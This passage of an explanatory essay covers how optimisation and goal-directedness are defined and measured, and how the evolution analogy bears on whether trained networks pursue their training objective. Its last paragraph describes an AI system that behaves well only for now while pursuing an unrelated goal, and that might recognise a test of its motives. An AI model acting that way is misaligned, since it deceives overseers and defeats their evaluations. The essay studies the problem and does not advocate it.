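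A ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimising system in Flint's sense. Adding a robot that pushes the ball past obstacles makes it a stronger one, because the system can then recover from more kinds of disturbance. A tree also qualifies, since it grows back after someone cuts off a branch. A bottle with its cap on does not, because water that has escaped does not tend to return. Flint considered it a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimiser. A person earning money is an optimising system, and the liver is a necessary part of that system, as a fuel pump is of a moving car.

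The definition covers too much. A reviewer of the essay objected that pandemics and runaway global warming would also count, though the remedies they need are very different from those AI needs. The reviewer thought an agent must also be able to learn, so that it can succeed in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. *Defining optimization*, a reference page, lists simple systems that settle into a fixed state among the difficult cases, because people are mostly interested in optimisation that is surprising or impressive.

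The population of cooperators and defectors described earlier is an optimising system in Flint's sense, because adding more cooperators only delays the defectors' takeover. However, its target is the state with the lowest mean fitness.

| System | Searches internally (Hubinger and colleagues) | Steers as it goes (Demski's "control") | Converges despite disturbance (Flint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
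| Ball in a valley | No | No | Yes, weakly |
| Tree | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program against a weak player | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperators and defectors | No | No | Yes |

Filan wrote in a later review of his essay that he knew of no definition that avoids his counterexamples and lets people tell from a system's mechanism whether it is an optimiser.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 comparison of several proposals, raises the hope of measuring optimisation on one consistent scale, as engineers measure information in bits. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed one of the most precise measures so far. They began with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

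Suppose a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. One considers model mice that pursue cheese with every degree of competence but are otherwise as random as possible, and picks the model that best predicts the real mouse. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing:

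0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½ = 0.19.

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. Dividing these scores by ln 2 converts them to bits, making them comparable with Yudkowsky's measure. His measure gives the mouse one bit for each success and zero for each failure.

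| How often the mouse gets the cheese | Average optimisation power (bits) | Goal-directedness (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 |

The two measures agree on only one of the five mice in the table, the perfect one. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has no optimisation power with respect to getting it, but it has the highest possible goal-directedness, because MacDermott and colleagues measure how well the cheese explains the mouse's movements, regardless of whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

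They also tested the measure in a small simulated grid, where an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they used whichever goal best explained the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares.

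A system's score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness depends on which variables one examines. Any system that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, if "doing exactly that" counts as a goal. A system can also score low because the chosen variables leave out what it was pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that those variables provide, and do not take a low score to mean that a system has no goals.

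Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are weak. They argue, for instance, that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, but the measure gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero, which seems right. Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese or any food, and its behaviour in the maze fits all three. They also imagine two mice competing for one piece. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, so there is no single best strategy to judge either mouse against. Biologists faced the same difficulty with hawks and doves, and turned to stable strategies instead of maxima.

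Another problem is that a system can fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring an AI system's abilities first and then comparing its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Everitt's team found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over between tasks.

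Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, as it moved through text mazes one step at a time. Its choices were less accurate in larger mazes and in those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in every run. When the experimenters removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

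These results could mean that the model has a weak goal of collecting keys, or that it mistakes a key for part of the task. Arghal and colleagues trained separate programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Some of its apparent mistakes might therefore be sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. The study covers only one model in a very simple world, but it provides the kind of internal evidence Filan wanted.

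### How far the parallel with fitness goes

Two organisms can rank in one order by lifetime offspring and in the opposite order by growth rate, and measures of optimisation conflict in a similar way over the mouse that avoids cheese. The measures in both fields are exact, and the choice between them depends on the question. Yudkowsky's measure suits the question of how good an outcome was, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure suits the question of whether a goal explains the behaviour. Some measures in both fields also depend on a background. An organism's invasion fitness depends on which types already live in the habitat, and optimisation power depends on what would probably have happened otherwise.

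Biologists could tell when they had chosen the wrong measure of fitness. If early breeders have the higher growth rate but late breeders take over, growth rate was the wrong measure for that population. Alignment researchers have no comparable outcome that every measure of optimisation is supposed to predict. They also disagree about which cases count as optimisation. Nearly all biologists accept that the peppered moth changed through natural selection, so a definition of selection that left it out would be a bad one. Demski considers it a defect if a definition of optimisation leaves out trees, while Hubinger and colleagues find that acceptable.

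Population geneticists knew from Mendel's work what passes from parents to offspring, and could count it. Nobody has identified a comparable unit for goals inside a neural network. AI researchers have an easier task than biologists in one respect, because programmers write down a network's training objective and a computer calculates the score at every step, while no one wrote down an objective for natural selection. But researchers do not know whether the trained network pursues that objective, some other one or none.

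### The argument from human evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to illustrate how a network could come to pursue something other than its training objective. To a first approximation, they write, evolution selected organisms for inclusive fitness and produced human brains, which search for ways to achieve other aims. People rarely care how common their alleles are, and some decide not to have children. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make this argument central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Ancestors who enjoyed sweet food obtained more energy and left more descendants, so people today like sweetness. But people have since invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training an AI system to behave well gives its makers little control over what it will want when it has new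 options.

The argument combines several claims, and the disputes about fitness affect only some of them.

| Claim | Does it depend on what "fitness" means? | Does it require selection to maximise fitness? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection optimised our ancestors for fitness. | Yes | Yes, if taken literally |
| People do not try to maximise their fitness. | Hardly, since few people aim at any version of it | No |
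| People now act in ways that reduce their fitness. | Yes | No |
| AI training will produce a similar mismatch. | No | No, but it requires training to resemble selection |

The claim that selection optimised our ancestors for fitness is too strong if taken literally. Selection can lower a population's mean fitness, and genetic obstacles can keep organisms from the best available design. Natural selection also does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, because it has no explicitly represented objective. They acknowledge that they simplify the situation and do not expect their analogy with natural selection to survive "intense scrutiny".

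A weaker premise, however, is enough to show that a process can favour one result and produce agents who pursue others. Selection spread certain desires because, in past conditions, people who had them left more descendants, without requiring anyone to want descendants as such. This is much weaker evidence of how often the same thing will happen in AI training, where some causes of imperfect adaptation, such as the reshuffling of genes in each generation, are absent.

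Whether people now reduce their fitness depends on the measure. A woman who has no children instead of two has a classical fitness of zero. But if her help lets her full sister raise four extra children, she breaks even under Hamilton's rule, because ½ × 4 = 2. The size of the human population, which some people cite as a sign of success, does not bear on the question, because selection depends on how variants within a population compare. Many couples who use contraception could raise more surviving children, and few of them make up the difference by helping relatives, so on most measures people do reduce their fitness.

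The mismatch between human behaviour and reproductive success may not last, since it could partly be a delay in selection's response. The contraceptive pill has been available only since 1960, so selection has had two or three generations to respond. A heritable trait that led people to have 10 per cent more surviving children would take about 96 generations to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, or 2,400 years at 25 years per generation. Developers can retrain an AI system much faster, but only if they notice the problem while they can still correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would get a second chance.

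Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, objects mainly to the comparison between evolution and training. In an interview with Filan for AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, he discussed what the way people learn during their lives implies for neural networks. Genes build a brain with certain reward circuits and ways of learning, and experience then shapes what the person values. Training adjusts a network's weights directly in response to what the network does, so Pope considers it closer to a person's learning than to evolution. Someone who tries ice cream and comes to like it has learned to value something that set off their reward circuits, much as one would expect.

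The size of the genome supports his argument. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, which can hold at most six billion bits, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. With only about one bit for every 16,000 connections, genes cannot specify a person's values in much detail. A training algorithm, by contrast, can adjust every weight in a network.

Pope's objection weakens the evidence from evolution, but there is another reason training may not produce the program its designers want. In the maze with red doors, the training algorithm may work perfectly, yet the program could have learned to seek either doors or red things. Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported a real case in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

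Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies fitness to training by calling an AI system's behaviour "fit" if reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward, would favour it. An AI could behave in a highly fit way because it wants reward for its own sake, because it has a collection of habits suited to different situations, or because it pursues some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well for now. Fit behaviour therefore doesn't reveal which motive produced it. The gardener who kept only tall plants couldn't see their hidden alleles either, but could detect them by breeding from the plants. To identify an AI system's motive, researchers need a test in which the possible motives lead to different behaviour, and a system that behaves well only for now might recognise the test.
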